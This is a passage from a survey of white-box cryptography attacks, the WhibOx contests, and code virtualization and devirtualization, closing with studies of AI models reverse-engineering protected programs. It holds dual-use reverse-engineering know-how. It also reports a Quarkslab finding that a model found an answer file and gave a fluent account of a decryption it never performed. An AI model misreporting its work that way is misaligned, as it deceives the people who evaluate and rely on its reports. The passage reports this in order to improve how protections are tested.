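Linear algebra avoids this search. In *Attacks and Countermeasures for White-box Designs*, Biryukov and Udovenko treat the bits recorded at one position over all the runs as a column. If the guess is right, the exclusive-or of the columns that contain the shares equals the column of predicted bits. The attacker can find these columns by solving a system of linear equations, however many shares there are. With 1,000 positions, this takes roughly a billion steps, while trying every set of ten positions would mean about 2.6 × 10^23 tests. If there are 50 more runs than positions, the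 equations for a random wrong prediction have a solution with a probability of at most 2^−50. Goubin and co-workers discovered the same attack independently and used it to break the winning program in a 2017 contest.

Faults can also reveal where the shares are. Flipping any one share of x flips x, so if the program has no effective protection against faults, flipping any share of the same bit produces the same wrong output. The attacker flips each recorded bit in turn and groups the positions that produce the same wrong output.

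### Shuffling, dummy operations and non-linear shares

To defeat the attack with linear equations, a designer can make the shares appear in different places in different runs. The program might shuffle the order of its operations and the memory locations of the shares, again using bits calculated from the plaintext. Random delays alone are useless because the attacker can also record the instructions and use them to realign the runs.

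*Higher-Order DCA against Standard Side-Channel Countermeasures* (Bogdanov, Rivain and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much protection shuffling adds to masking. In its example, an attacker who only records the program needs about 1,600 recordings and 2^33 steps for a 90% chance of finding a key byte split into three shares. With eight shares, this rises to about 130 billion recordings and 2^85 steps. Shuffling is therefore a substantial defence against passive attacks, but an attacker can still open the code and look for the calculation that controls it.

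Another possibility is to combine the shares in a non-linear way. For example, a program could represent x by three bits with

x = ab ⊕ c.

No exclusive-or of a, b and c equals x in every run, so the linear equations have no solution. But c equals x unless a and b are both 1. If the three bits look random apart from this relation, c equals x in three quarters of the runs, and ordinary DCA finds a difference of 0.5.

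Biryukov and Udovenko therefore suggest combining two kinds of masking, first non-linear masking against linear algebra attacks, then ordinary exclusive-or shares against correlation attacks. They proved that their non-linear scheme resists the linear attack if the masks are random. An attacker can still add the product of every two recorded bits to the equations as a new column. For 1,000 positions, that gives about 500,000 columns, and ordinary elimination would take about 10^17 steps. The number of steps falls sharply if the attacker can narrow the search to a small part of the program.

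In 2021, Seker and colleagues combined linear and non-linear masking in a single scheme. That same year, Biryukov and Udovenko proposed dummy shuffling, which hides the real computation among dummy ones, and proved that it protects against the linear attack under suitable assumptions. *Higher-Order DCA Attacks on White-Box Implementations with Masking and Shuffling Countermeasures* (2023) described improved attacks on both defences and recovered the key from the scheme by Seker and colleagues. These attacks also use data dependencies, or information about which values the program calculates from which others.

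Biryukov and Udovenko had already warned that masking hides only the values in a computation, and that a designer must also hide its structure, including where the shares are and where the masks come from. They left the problem of hiding structure for future work, so the security of a masked program still depends partly on heuristic obfuscation. For keys that must stay secret for more than a short time, Alpirez Bock and colleagues consider tamper-resistant hardware a much better choice.

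## The WhibOx contests and what white-box designs now promise

Researchers have mostly attacked published designs, but companies sell white-box programs whose designs they keep secret. The four public WhibOx contests, held in 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2024, also tested secret designs. The organisers saw that industry wanted white-box cryptography although nobody could build it "in a scientifically valid sense", and that some companies had resorted to home-made methods.

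### Rules and scoring

Designers submitted C programs, each with a secret key inside. The server checked that each program worked and published its source code, and anyone could then try to extract the key. Neither designers nor attackers had to explain their methods, and both could remain anonymous.

Under the rules of WhibOx (2017), a program that survived for n days was worth n(n + 1)/2 points. The first person to break it received that many points, and the program's score then fell to zero as fast as it had risen. Designers were ranked by the highest score any of their programs reached, and attackers by their highest-scoring break.

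From 2019, small and fast programs earned points more quickly. WhibOx's *Competition Rules* for that year multiply the square of the number of days by

log₂(2/(t·s·m)),

where t, s and m are the fractions of the permitted running time, program size and memory that the program uses. A program at all three limits has a factor of 1, and one that uses a quarter of each allowance has a factor of 7.

| Contest | Task | Entries | Maximum time and program size | Longest survival |
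|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 1 second, 20 MB | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 1 second, 20 MB | Three outlasted the contest and fell a few weeks later |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 3 seconds, 20 MB | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 10 seconds, 50 MB | Almost 5 days |

### How the 2017 winner came apart

Attackers broke all 94 programs in 2017, 86% of them within a day. There were 877 successful breaks in total because many contestants attacked the same programs.

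In *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, Treff (2019) later checked how many of the programs an attacker could break without much reverse engineering. Differential computation analysis (DCA) broke 50, of which 14 were plain AES with no protection. A script that injected faults broke another seven, and injecting faults by hand broke seven more.

The winning program, by Biryukov and Udovenko, lasted 28 days, and the runner-up lasted 12. In *How to Reveal the Secrets of an Obscure White-Box Implementation* (2018), Goubin, Paillier and colleagues describe how they broke the winner. Its source code was about 28 megabytes and contained some 1,200 functions with meaningless names. Only 210 of these mattered, and they were copies of 20 simple operations. An interpreter called them in the order given by 15.3 megabytes of custom bytecode.

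Goubin and his co-authors first simulated the interpreter, which gave them an ordinary sequence of operations on bits. They found that the program ran 4,096 AES computations side by side, three with the real key and the rest with fake ones. They then isolated one of the real computations as a circuit of about 600,000 gates.

They then ran this circuit many times and looked for gates they could remove, such as those that always gave the same output or duplicated another gate. To find gates that only produced random-looking masks, they flipped a gate's output and checked whether the final result stayed the same. After several rounds, about 280,000 gates were left.

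Next, the attackers drew a graph showing which gates supplied inputs to which others. The graph had distinct clusters near the beginning of the circuit, and each appeared to compute one S-box. They applied the linear-equation attack on masking to the bits leaving each cluster and recovered the key bytes.

Only this last step dealt with the mathematics of AES. The layers of obfuscation had delayed the attackers, but after removing them, the attackers needed only linear algebra to find the key.

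### Did anything survive the 2019 contest?

Attackers made 124 breaks in the second contest, WhibOx (2019), which Biryukov and Udovenko also won. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues write in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (2022) that some programs survived all attacks, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues write that attackers extracted the keys from every program.

The organisers' closing slides for WhibOx 2019 list three programs as unbroken, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues note in a footnote that these were broken a few weeks after the contest. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020) report breaking all three in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*.

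Surviving to the end of the contest was also easier than it sounds, because many designers submitted just before the deadline of 1 August and attacks closed on 21 August. A program posted at the deadline had to remain unbroken for only 20 days, eight fewer than the 2017 winner lasted.

Goubin, Rivain and Wang's attack targets programs that combine masking with shuffling. Trying every possible set of shares would take too long, but the program's computations reveal which shares belong together. To multiply two hidden bits x and y, the program normally multiplies every share of x by every share of y. The attacker can therefore pick one share of y, list everything the program multiplies it by, and combine the list by exclusive-or to get x. This takes roughly one test per recorded value.

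Two of the three programs had a further defence. According to the full paper, *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures*, many different keys looked correct in the first round, probably because the programs also ran computations with dummy keys. The attackers moved to the last round, where they could work backwards from the real ciphertext. A dummy computation was unlikely to produce that ciphertext, and the real key stood out clearly in 5,000 recordings.

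The 2019 rules also gave points for decrypting a single ciphertext without finding the key, which the organisers thought might be much easier. However, every successful decryption came after someone had already extracted the key.

### Signatures turned out to be harder to protect

In 2021 the organisers replaced AES with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm that cryptocurrency wallets use, among others. To sign a hash e with the private key d, a program chooses a secret number k, called a nonce. It multiplies a fixed point on an elliptic curve by k, takes a number r from the result, and computes

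s = (e + rd)/k modulo n,

where n is public. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k can calculate d = (ks − e)/r. And if the program ever uses the same k for two hashes e and e′, the two signatures reveal it, because

k = (e′ − e)/(s′ − s).

Because a white-box attacker can switch off any outside source of randomness, the designers had to calculate the nonce k from the hash by a hidden rule, and many chose a bad one. Barbu and colleagues, including one of the attacking teams, tried 32,896 simple hashes on each program. In 60% of the programs, two of these hashes produced the same nonce.

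A fault attack worked even better, breaking 75% of the programs. The attackers signed the same hash twice and disturbed the calculation of r in the second run. The program used the same k both times, so dividing the difference between the two values of r by the difference between the two values of s gave k/d, from which they could calculate d. *Attacks Against White-Box ECDSA and Discussion of Countermeasures*, another report on the contest, proposes masking the sensitive values but says this may only make such attacks harder.

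In the third contest, WhibOx 2021, none of the 97 entries lasted more than 35 hours. Thirty of them handled the key or the nonce with no protection, and fault attacks alone broke 69% of the other 67. One team built the two best programs by turning the signature algorithm into systems of equations and disguising them. The smaller program survived for 33 hours and the other for 35, but the smaller one won because its size and speed earned it points faster. The designers say that anyone who knows the design can easily break either program after reverse-engineering the code.

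WhibOx's *Competition Rules* for 2024 gave ECDSA designers looser limits of ten seconds per signature and 50 megabytes each for the program and its memory. Attackers still broke every entry. In the final results of WhibOx (2024), a team from the security company IDEMIA won the design prize with 224.03 points, ahead of a team from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security with 160.15. The German team led the attackers' table with 224.03 points and the IDEMIA team came second with 160.15, so each had been the first to break the other's best program.

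### How much the contests say about commercial products

The share of programs broken within a day is a poor guide to commercial security, because anyone could enter any program, including unprotected AES. The best programs are more informative because their designers were specialists, some of whom worked for companies that sell security products.

A vendor can use defences that the contests excluded, such as shipping compiled code instead of source code, adding checks for debuggers, and tying the program to a device or a server. The AES contests also required standard AES without external encodings, as CryptoExperts' *The WhibOx Competition Returns* (2018) specifies. A vendor that controls both ends of the system can use such encodings to block DCA.

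In other ways, contestants had it easier than vendors. A video player cannot take a second and use 20 megabytes to decrypt 16 bytes. Treff notes that contestants could add useless operations to make recordings longer, which would be undesirable in a real product. Publishing the source code probably helped attackers less than it seems, because the best programs were heavily obfuscated and DCA works on compiled code anyway.

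The attackers were volunteers competing for small prizes, which totaled $2,000 in each of the 2021 and 2024 contests. A criminal group that expected to earn millions could hire more people and keep working past the deadline. But the volunteers included some of the leading experts on these attacks, whom such a group might struggle to match. They also worked without today's AI models, which can speed up the analysis of unfamiliar code. Manual analysis was the main obstacle for the attackers in 2017, so the same program might well be broken sooner now.

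In the WhibOx contests, specialists with secret designs and generous limits protected a standard algorithm's key for a few weeks at best. This doesn't prove that every commercial product is weak, but a vendor who promises to keep a key secret for years using software alone has no public evidence for the claim.

### Replacing keys before attackers find them

Some vendors promise less. Treff describes the industry's idea of "secure" as roughly "not broken in ≤ x days". The program should resist automated attacks, and the vendor should replace it before anyone can finish a manual attack.

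Suppose a vendor issues a new program with a new key every two weeks, and an attacker needs four weeks to break each version. The attacker never obtains a key while it is in use. Frequent replacement works for live broadcasts but is much weaker for a film, because attackers can save the encrypted file and decrypt it once they recover the key.

The plan also assumes that each new version takes as long to break as the last. Treff raises this problem with the question "Break one, break all?" The people who broke the 2017 winner had to work out its interpreter and its 4,096 parallel computations. If the next version had differed only in its key and function names, they could have reused most of that work. Vendors therefore have to keep changing the design as well as the key, and no proof establishes how much change is enough. The only public evidence is the record of survival times, which range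 from minutes to weeks.

Key replacement does nothing to stop code lifting while a version is current. Designers have proposed several other defences against this.

### Making the program too large to copy

A program is incompressible if it is very large and stops working when anyone removes a substantial part of it. Designers hope its size will make it inconvenient to share. At an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, sending a 10-gigabyte program takes more than two hours, and malware that tried to send it from a phone might attract attention.

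Designers usually achieve this with a new cipher that relies on huge tables of random-looking values. A short master key generates the tables, so the vendor's server needs to store only that key, while each customer needs the full tables. AES is unsuitable because its key has only 16 bytes, and anyone who extracted it could replace the large program with a tiny one. To make an AES program incompressible, designers would first have to prevent key extraction, which the contestants failed to do.

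Incompressibility has the best theoretical support of all these goals. Alpirez Bock and colleagues cite encryption schemes whose incompressibility follows from a standard assumption, that one-way permutations exist. But the guarantee covers only the program's size. One of these schemes uses a very large key to authenticate each message and a key of ordinary size to encrypt it. A white-box attacker can read the smaller key from the program and use it to decrypt messages, without copying the large one.

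Incompressibility also does not prevent a complete copy from working. People who share films online already exchange files of several gigabytes, so the size of the program may not deter them for long. Honest customers have to download and store it too. Alpirez Bock and colleagues think the method suits programs that a company delivers on its own hardware, such as a cable television box, better than programs for phones and small connected devices.

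### Tracing the person who leaked a copy

A vendor can instead put a different watermark in each customer's program, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. In 2013 Delerablée, Lepoint, Paillier and Rivain defined this goal for white-box programs and based a scheme on an existing traitor-tracing method, which is designed to work even if several customers combine their copies to hide the source of a leak.

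Tracing may deter a subscriber who fears losing an account or being sued, but the leaked copy keeps working. The subscriber can also avoid the program's watermark by sharing the decrypted film instead. Tracing is useless for payment apps, because the person who misuses the copy is a thief and the watermark would identify the victim.

### Tying the program to a device

Hardware-binding is meant to make a copied program useless on any other device. In the version that Alpirez Bock and colleagues define, the device contains a secret master key. Before encrypting a message, the program sends the device a query. The device calculates a response from the query, the program's label and the master key. The program checks the response with its own subkey and encrypts the message only if the response is correct. If the subkey leaks, the vendor can create a new one and reissue the program without replacing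 the device.

An attacker could record a correct response and supply it to a copy of the program on another phone. To limit this, the program derives each query from the message, so a recorded response works for only one message. The query must also not reveal the message, because the attacker can read the query on its way to the device.

A white-box attacker might also try to remove the check, as the colleague did with the mailbox filter, so the check has to be inseparable from the encryption. In 2019 Alpirez Bock and four co-authors proved that a payment app can bind the two in this way, but their proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and a secure hardware component. Commercial products already offer hardware-binding, but the proof doesn't cover them because they don't use iO, which is too slow to run.

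Binding should prevent an attacker from taking the program and using it independently. But even perfect binding would not stop malware from using the program on the victim's own phone. For example, the malware could pass the app's output to a distant payment terminal, a case that Alpirez Bock and colleagues leave to separate countermeasures.

They also proposed a new kind of contest in which the server would act as the device, and speculated that programs might then survive for more than eight weeks. The 2021 and 2024 contests still used only programs that run on any computer, so they provide no evidence about this.

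Application-binding ties the cryptographic program to other software instead, such as the part of an app that asks for a password or rejects invalid payments. The owner can then move the app to a new phone, and a thief who copies it still lacks the password. But malware on the phone can record the password as the owner types it. Alpirez Bock and colleagues considered it arbitrary to write a definition that forbids this, since a white-box attacker can watch everything else. They left the goal without a formal definition, so designers have no precise statement to prove yet.

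## Code virtualization and how analysts undo it

The program that won the 2017 WhibOx contest ran its cipher through a custom interpreter, which the attackers had to simulate before they could study the cipher. This defence is called code virtualization. Two widely used commercial protectors, VMProtect and Themida, offer it for any code a customer selects. Researchers often experiment with Tigress, an academic tool.

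Companies commonly obfuscate licence checks, according to *Loki* (2022), and most copy protection for games relies on some kind of obfuscation. Malware writers use the same products. The makers of the SpyEye malware kit protected its builder with VMProtect, according to *VMHunt*, by Xu, Ming and colleagues.

### From three instructions to fifteen bytes

Native code uses instructions with published meanings, so any disassembler can display it. A protector translates selected code into bytecode for a custom instruction set and adds an interpreter to run that bytecode, so the original instructions no longer appear in the file.

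On an ordinary PC, a function that adds 1,024 to a number needs three instructions, which copy the number, add 1,024 and return. The function receives the number in one of the processor's registers, edi, and returns the result in another, eax. The translation below handles the addition the same way as an example by Xu and colleagues, but its code numbers are invented.

| Native instruction | Virtual instructions | Bytecode |
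|---|---|---|
| mov eax, edi | push register 5; pop into register 0 | 17 5; 62 0 |
| add eax, 1024 | push 1024; push register 0; add; pop into register 0 | 203 0 4 0 0; 17 0; 88; 62 0 |
| ret | exit | 141 |

The interpreter first copies the processor's registers into its own virtual registers, so edi becomes register 5 and eax becomes register 0. It also keeps a virtual program counter, which holds its current position in the bytecode. At position 0 it reads 17 and jumps to the handler for 17, a short piece of native code that pushes a register onto a stack. The handler reads the next byte, 5, and pushes register 5.

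If the input is 10, the first two virtual instructions put 10 into register 0. The next two push 1,024 and 10, the "add" handler replaces them with 1,034, and the last "pop" moves the sum into register 0. The exit handler copies the virtual registers back into the real ones, and the program continues with 1,034 in eax.

An analyst who opens the file sees the interpreter and 15 bytes of data that mean nothing without it. The protector can choose new code numbers for every program, so 88 may mean "add" in one and "pop" in another. It can also give one operation several numbers, or combine a common sequence of operations into one handler.

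### Obscuring the interpreter

The "add" handler is easy to recognise if it contains an ordinary addition. Protectors therefore rewrite such operations as mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions, which combine arithmetic with logical operations on individual bits. For example,

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2·(x AND y).

For 12 and 10, this gives 6 + 2·8 = 22. The protector can apply more such rules to each part of the result until the expression fills a page.

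It can also add opaque conditions, which always have the same outcome, although this is hard to see from the code. For example, x·(x + 1) is always even, so a program that tests whether it is odd never takes the "yes" branch, and the protector can fill that branch with junk. Slides from a 2024 talk at REcon, a reverse-engineering conference, list other features of Themida's engine, such as replacing constants with calculations and moving values from registers to memory.

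Early analysis tools looked for the interpreter's central loop, which reads a code number, jumps to a handler and starts again. Newer protectors remove the loop by ending each handler with its own jump to the next one. Xu and colleagues found that Code Virtualizer, from the makers of Themida, also inserts a fake loop with a steadily increasing counter. When they used it to protect four instructions, a single run executed between 81,952 and 97,644 instructions, and the fake loop produced about 90% of the junk instructions. Two published tools analysed the fake loop and missed the real interpreter.

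A protector can also run one interpreter inside another. *Static Devirtualization of Themida* (IDontCode and naci, 2026) explains that Themida supports this because it keeps the virtual registers and stack inside the program file instead of on the processor's normal stack.

Virtualization makes programs larger and slower. In *Pushan*, Sudhir, Basque and colleagues (2026) report that a 15-instruction test function grew to 37,951 instructions under VMProtect and 163,950 under Themida. Xu and colleagues cite measurements in which programs ran between 1.9 and 660.9 times slower with 10% of their code virtualized. With 30% virtualized, most of the test programs crashed. Developers therefore tend to virtualize only a few sensitive functions, which also helps analysts locate those functions.

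### Why an interpreter gives its program away

The file has to contain both the bytecode and the interpreter, which is native code that the processor can run. Together they have to do what the original function did, so an input of 10 must still leave 1,034 in eax. An analyst can in principle remove the thousands of extra instructions, because they either have no effect on that result or cancel out.

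Some attackers don't need to undo the virtualization. If a virtualized licence check returns "yes" or "no" to ordinary code, they can change the answer after the interpreter exits. They can also call a virtualized function from their own program without understanding how it works, and they can often extract the key from a virtualized cipher by recording its runs.

Sudhir and colleagues explain that to recover the function itself by hand, an analyst has to find the interpreter, match code numbers to handlers, work out what each handler does, and write a disassembler for the invented instruction set. The analyst can start reading the program only after these steps. Researchers have automated most of this work.

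### Recording a run and discarding the junk

Xu and colleagues find the interpreter by looking for where a program enters and leaves it. The interpreter must save all the processor's registers when it starts and restore them when it finishes, whether or not it has a central loop. Their tool, VMHunt, records the program running, simplifies disguised save and restore operations, and marks the code between them.

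An analyst can also search the file without running it. In *Towards LLM-Based Analysis of Virtualization-Obfuscated Code through Automated Data Generation* (2026), a language model trained for the task labelled handlers, dispatchers and other parts of interpreters with 99.8% accuracy. The labels show where these parts are, but the analyst still has to work out what the bytecode does.

After VMHunt finds the virtualized part of a run, it traces backwards from the values that the interpreter returns to the ordinary program and keeps only the instructions that affected them. In one test, Xu and colleagues added two virtualized sections to the text-search program grep. The run contained 1,072,446 instructions, including 299,186 in the virtualized sections. VMHunt reduced those 299,186 to 1,613. It did about as well on five other open-source programs and found the virtualized code in all ten malware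 samples they tried. In one sample, a ransomware program, the hidden code generated the encryption key from the program's start time, so victims could have calculated the key themselves.

VMAttack, an earlier tool by Kalysch, Götzfried and Müller, shortened recordings of programs protected with VMProtect by 89.86% on average when it used only the recording, and by 96.67% when it also analysed the file. A 96.67% reduction leaves about one instruction in 30, or 3,000 from a recording of 90,000. VMAttack works only on stack-based interpreters, and it was one of the two tools misled by the fake loop.

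These percentages measure how much an analyst no longer has to read, not whether the analyst can understand the rest. They cover only what happened in the recorded run.

### Running the program on symbols

In symbolic execution, a tool runs the code with a symbol such as x in place of the input and records each result as a formula. For the example function, the "add" handler would turn 1024 and x into 1024 + x, and the tool would report that eax ends as x + 1024. If the handler used the disguised addition, the formula would be

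(x ⊕ 1024) + 2·(x AND 1024),

and an automatic solver could check that this always equals x + 1024.

Xu and colleagues used such a solver to compare their formulas with those from the unprotected programs, and all of them matched. They also shortened the formulas by letting a single value be partly known and partly symbolic. For grep, the resulting formula had 71 lines and took 12 seconds to solve, compared with 671 lines and 90 seconds when the tool had to treat each byte as entirely known or entirely symbolic.

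But a recording follows only one path through the program. To see the other side of a branch, the tool has to find an input that leads there, and a program can make this extremely hard. Sudhir and colleagues wrote a function that prints "Correct!" only if a hash of the input equals a certain number. A standard solver failed to find an input that worked within three hours, even on the unprotected version. So a tool that relies on recordings would never show the analyst the code that prints "Correct!".

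### Guessing what a handler does

Another approach is program synthesis. Without analyzing the handler's code, the analyst runs it on chosen inputs and searches for a short expression that gives the same outputs. Blazytko and co-workers published Syntia, a tool that does this, in 2017.

Suppose a handler turns 1 and 2 into 3. It might be computing an addition, an OR or an exclusive-or. If it also turns 12 and 10 into 22, only addition fits, because OR would give 14 and exclusive-or would give 6. Testing inputs and outputs this way is no harder when the handler's internal expression is a page long. But the method doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a handler could behave like an addition on every tested input and differently on a rare one. It also works best when each handler does something simple, so a protector can resist it by merging several operations into one handler.

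### Letting a compiler remove the interpreter

Compilers routinely simplify code by calculating constants in advance and deleting results that nobody uses. Analysts can apply the same methods to an interpreter, because its bytecode is constant. If the byte at position 0 is always 17, the interpreter always jumps to the same handler from there, and a compiler can replace the lookup and the jump with the handler's own code. After doing this for all 15 bytes of the example, it has roughly this program, in which s₀ and s₁ are places on the stack and r₀ is virtual register 0:

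1. s₀ = edi
2. r₀ = s₀
3. s₀ = 1024
4. s₁ = r₀
5. s₀ = s₀ + s₁
6. r₀ = s₀
7. eax = r₀

The compiler then replaces each intermediate value with the expression it came from and deletes the assignments that are no longer used, which leaves eax = edi + 1024. The analyst doesn't need to write a disassembler for the bytecode.

Analysts usually do this with LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, after translating ("lifting") the native code into LLVM's intermediate language. Standard LLVM is not enough on its own, so a 2021 series of posts on secret club, a reverse-engineering blog, added seven optimisation steps designed for the job and showed six functions recovered from VMProtect. *VMProtect-devirtualization* (Salwan, 2022) combined LLVM with symbolic execution, but only for pure functions, whose results depend only on their inputs.

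A later tool, *Mergen*, works without recording a run of the program. Its documentation shows it recovering a very small function, which calculates a + b − c, from code protected with VMProtect's "ultra" setting, with all the product's other protections switched off. The slides *Static and Generic Deobfuscation and Devirtualization with LLVM*, which describe Mergen's method, list loops without a fixed limit and complex mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions as remaining difficulties.

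### Recovering code protected by Themida

Analysts once identified handlers by comparing them with known patterns, as in Back Engineering Labs' *VMProtect 2*. IDontCode and naci tried this and advise against it, because any small change by the vendor can break the analyst's tool. In May 2026 they published a method for Themida that uses as little knowledge of the interpreter as possible.

They begin with every register unknown except the stack pointer, then translate instructions until the next jump depends on a value they haven't calculated. They then run general optimisations, which usually reduce the destination to a fixed address, and continue from there. If the destination still isn't fixed, either the code needs more optimisation or the original program had a branch there. Their software then turns the simplified result back into native code and puts it into the program. They describe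 the output as nearly identical to the original, and say the method works on a wide range of Themida versions and, with small changes, on almost any protector that uses an interpreter.

Sudhir and colleagues report measurements for a related method, also published in 2026. Their tool, Pushan, tries to recover the control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can follow which. In the example function, the handler for 17 runs at positions 0 and 9 of the bytecode. An ordinary analysis treats both uses as the same place in the program, so it produces a map of the interpreter. Pushan labels each block with both its address and the virtual program counter, so it keeps the two uses separate.

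Pushan also doesn't need to find an input for each branch, because it works out which destinations a jump could have without checking whether any input would lead there. It examines each labelled block once per pass, and if two paths bring different values to the same place, it treats the value as unknown and follows both outcomes. It can therefore find the "Correct!" branch without breaking the hash.

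| Test | Protector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 functions from malware, open-source software and test programs | VMProtect and Themida, 28 files in all | Exact control-flow graph for 17; lowest similarity 47% |
| 1,000 randomly generated hash functions | Tigress, three configurations | Exact graph for 982; 956 gave correct output on 100 inputs |
| Same 1,000, with an earlier tool by Salwan and co-workers | Tigress | Finished 647 within three days; exact graph for 68 |

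The VMProtect and Themida tests covered single functions of 15 to 274 instructions. Sudhir and colleagues switched off everything except virtualization. They used VMProtect 3.5.0 because compliance rules kept them from buying a newer version. The Tigress functions took an average of four to eight hours each, and one of the Themida functions took about ten. Pushan doesn't simplify mixed Boolean-arithmetic, so its output can have the right structure and still be hard to read. The recovered Tigress programs were nearly four times as long as the originals.

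Sudhir and colleagues also point out that a protector could counter Pushan by adding misleading paths that make it treat a constant as unknown, which would create false branches or hide real ones. They think more precise tracking would solve this, but they haven't built it.

Work on real targets is often less complete, but an attacker rarely needs the whole program. Back Engineering Labs only partially deobfuscated a set of Themida-protected programs used by ring-1.io, one of which loads before the operating system. The analysts still recovered several critical functions, enough to study how the software hides itself.

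### What language models have changed

In April 2026, Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a small program that accepts one password. The program didn't store the password, so the model had to work out a four-round cipher and reverse it. The researchers protected the program with Tigress in 21 ways and kept an unprotected copy. The model could use a disassembler and write scripts, but it couldn't run the program. A second copy of the model supervised it and stopped attempts that weren't making progress.

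| Protection | Result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Solved | $0.43 | 2 minutes |
| Mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Solved | $0.47 | 2 minutes |
| Flattened control flow | Solved | $1.27 | 7 minutes |
| Virtualization | Solved | $6.00 | 25 minutes |
| Virtualization and mixed Boolean-arithmetic | Solved | $3.85 | 19 minutes |
| Virtualization and encoded constants | Failed | About $5 | Stopped |
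| Native code generated only at run time | Failed | $5.90 | 32 minutes |
| Two nested interpreters | Failed | About $6 | Stopped |

Flattening puts all of a function's blocks under one central switch, which hides the order in which they run. The model solved eight of the 20 versions that produced a result, and none of the seven with the heaviest combinations. When two interpreters were nested, the model recovered the handlers and bytecode of one but used most of its budget doing so.

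The researchers then repeated six of the solved versions with Tigress's most aggressive options, and the model solved all of them again. The cost of solving flattening combined with mixed Boolean-arithmetic rose from $1.47 to $6.60, while the cost for virtualization alone fell from $6.00 to $5.07, so differences of a dollar or so probably mean little. Elastic's explanation is that Tigress's handlers stay small and easy to read, whereas flattening produces enormous functions that fill the model's memory. This fits Doria and colleagues' observation that strong models load much of a program at once and rarely return to code they have read, while people repeatedly reread the same functions.

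It is less clear how much a larger budget would help. Elastic's researchers think the model might have solved the harder versions with more time and some guidance. But *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 88 public puzzles and found that extra budget or reasoning effort turned few failed attempts into successes. The models usually mapped the program's structure but failed to understand what it computed. They could also produce some answers from the puzzle descriptions alone, which suggests they had memorised published solutions.

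Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, wrote 19 new programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and built their own protections to avoid memorised answers. In their tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely solved 5.8% of the programs on its first attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at maximum effort.

The choice of model mattered even more. In a separate comparison with fixed limits on time and steps, protection reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, although each point cost 1.5 times as much on protected programs. Its scores exclude the many tasks it refused on safety grounds. With its safeguards and budget limits removed, it solved 88.0% of all programs on the first attempt and 99.2% at least once in four attempts.

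GPT-6 Astra's results don't prove that it can undo VMProtect or Themida. Virtualization was only one of nine families of protection in the study, and it covered the code that loads and decrypts the program rather than the program's own functions. A model that gets past the loader can read those functions as ordinary native code. Still, Elastic's failures from April 2026 are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

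Models also combine well with conventional tools. Sudhir and colleagues used Pushan on a VMProtect-protected file that 28 of 72 antivirus programs had flagged. After 85 minutes, Pushan produced 476 lines of code for the virtualized function. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced these to about 30 and recognised a random-number generator. The researchers used the shorter version to decrypt the rest of the file and found that it was a tool for bypassing another program's licence check. According to a talk at REcon (2026), this kind of coordination is the real advance, because a model can run one simplification tool after another across a whole program without understanding the obfuscated code perfectly.

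### Agents that go around the protection

An AI model that can run code may work around obfuscation instead of removing it. The security company Quarkslab (2026) gave Claude models programs with hidden text, protected by flattening, opaque conditions and mixed Boolean-arithmetic. The models found the routine that decoded the text and copied it into a script or ran it in an emulator. This typically took about 45 minutes, and the researchers never saw a model undo a protection. In one case, the model checked whether a complicated expression depended on its input and, since it didn't, could calculate the hidden text directly.

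The models also cheated. One found a file containing the answers and wrote a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. Tests that measure protection by whether a model returns the right answer therefore also need to check how the model got it.

Defenders can exploit some of these habits. *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI agents on 24 competition puzzles, and the agents solved between 14 and 19. Removing the decompiler, which turns native code into something like C, changed the outcome for only four puzzles. False clues worked better. One puzzle used a little-known cipher with constants that resembled those of other ciphers, and in several attempts the agents pursued the wrong cipher until they ran out of time. All three agents failed on one program that resisted debugging.

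Elastic's researchers used Claude to write new defences against itself. In one, they split a password check into 20 pieces and hid them among 3,000 similar functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56 by finding a pattern that all the functions shared. After they varied the pattern and added decoys to the real path, the model failed after 46 minutes and $8.83. Another program, wrapped in 100,000 layers of encryption, took about 55 milliseconds to run, but the model's attempt to decrypt it without running it cost nearly $10. Elastic expects the defenders' advantage to shrink as agents get better tools for running programs.

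Quarkslab suggests mixing the results of environment checks into the decryption key. If the checks detect an emulator, the key comes out slightly wrong and the program returns plausible but false text, so the attacker doesn't notice the error. A patient attacker can still look for the checks or run the program on a real device.

### What a delay is worth

The delay or expense a protection must cause depends on what it protects. For malware, a few dollars per file can be enough. Sudhir and colleagues cite the security company Kaspersky, which detected about 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025. Analysing each one at $6 would cost $3 million a day, so a protection that a model can undo may still make it too expensive to analyse every file automatically.

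A game publisher is in a weaker position, because one person can break one copy and share the result. A cost of $6, or even $6,000, is unlikely to discourage a group that wants to release a cracked copy of a popular game. The publisher needs the protection to last through the first weeks of sales, which depends more on how many people have the skills to break it than on the price of computing. Public tools add to the number of such people. For example, a lifter released in a May 2026 post on secret club (2026) was built to make these methods easier for beginners.

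Nobody can say with much confidence how long a given protection will last. In 1997 and 1998, Collberg, Thomborson and Low proposed judging obfuscation by its potency (how much it confuses people), its resilience against automatic tools, its stealth and its overhead. De Sutter reports that researchers still measure overhead much more often than strength, and potency more often than resilience. They often measure potency with complexity formulas meant for ordinary software, such as program length, which a protector can increase by adding useless code that no analyst would read.

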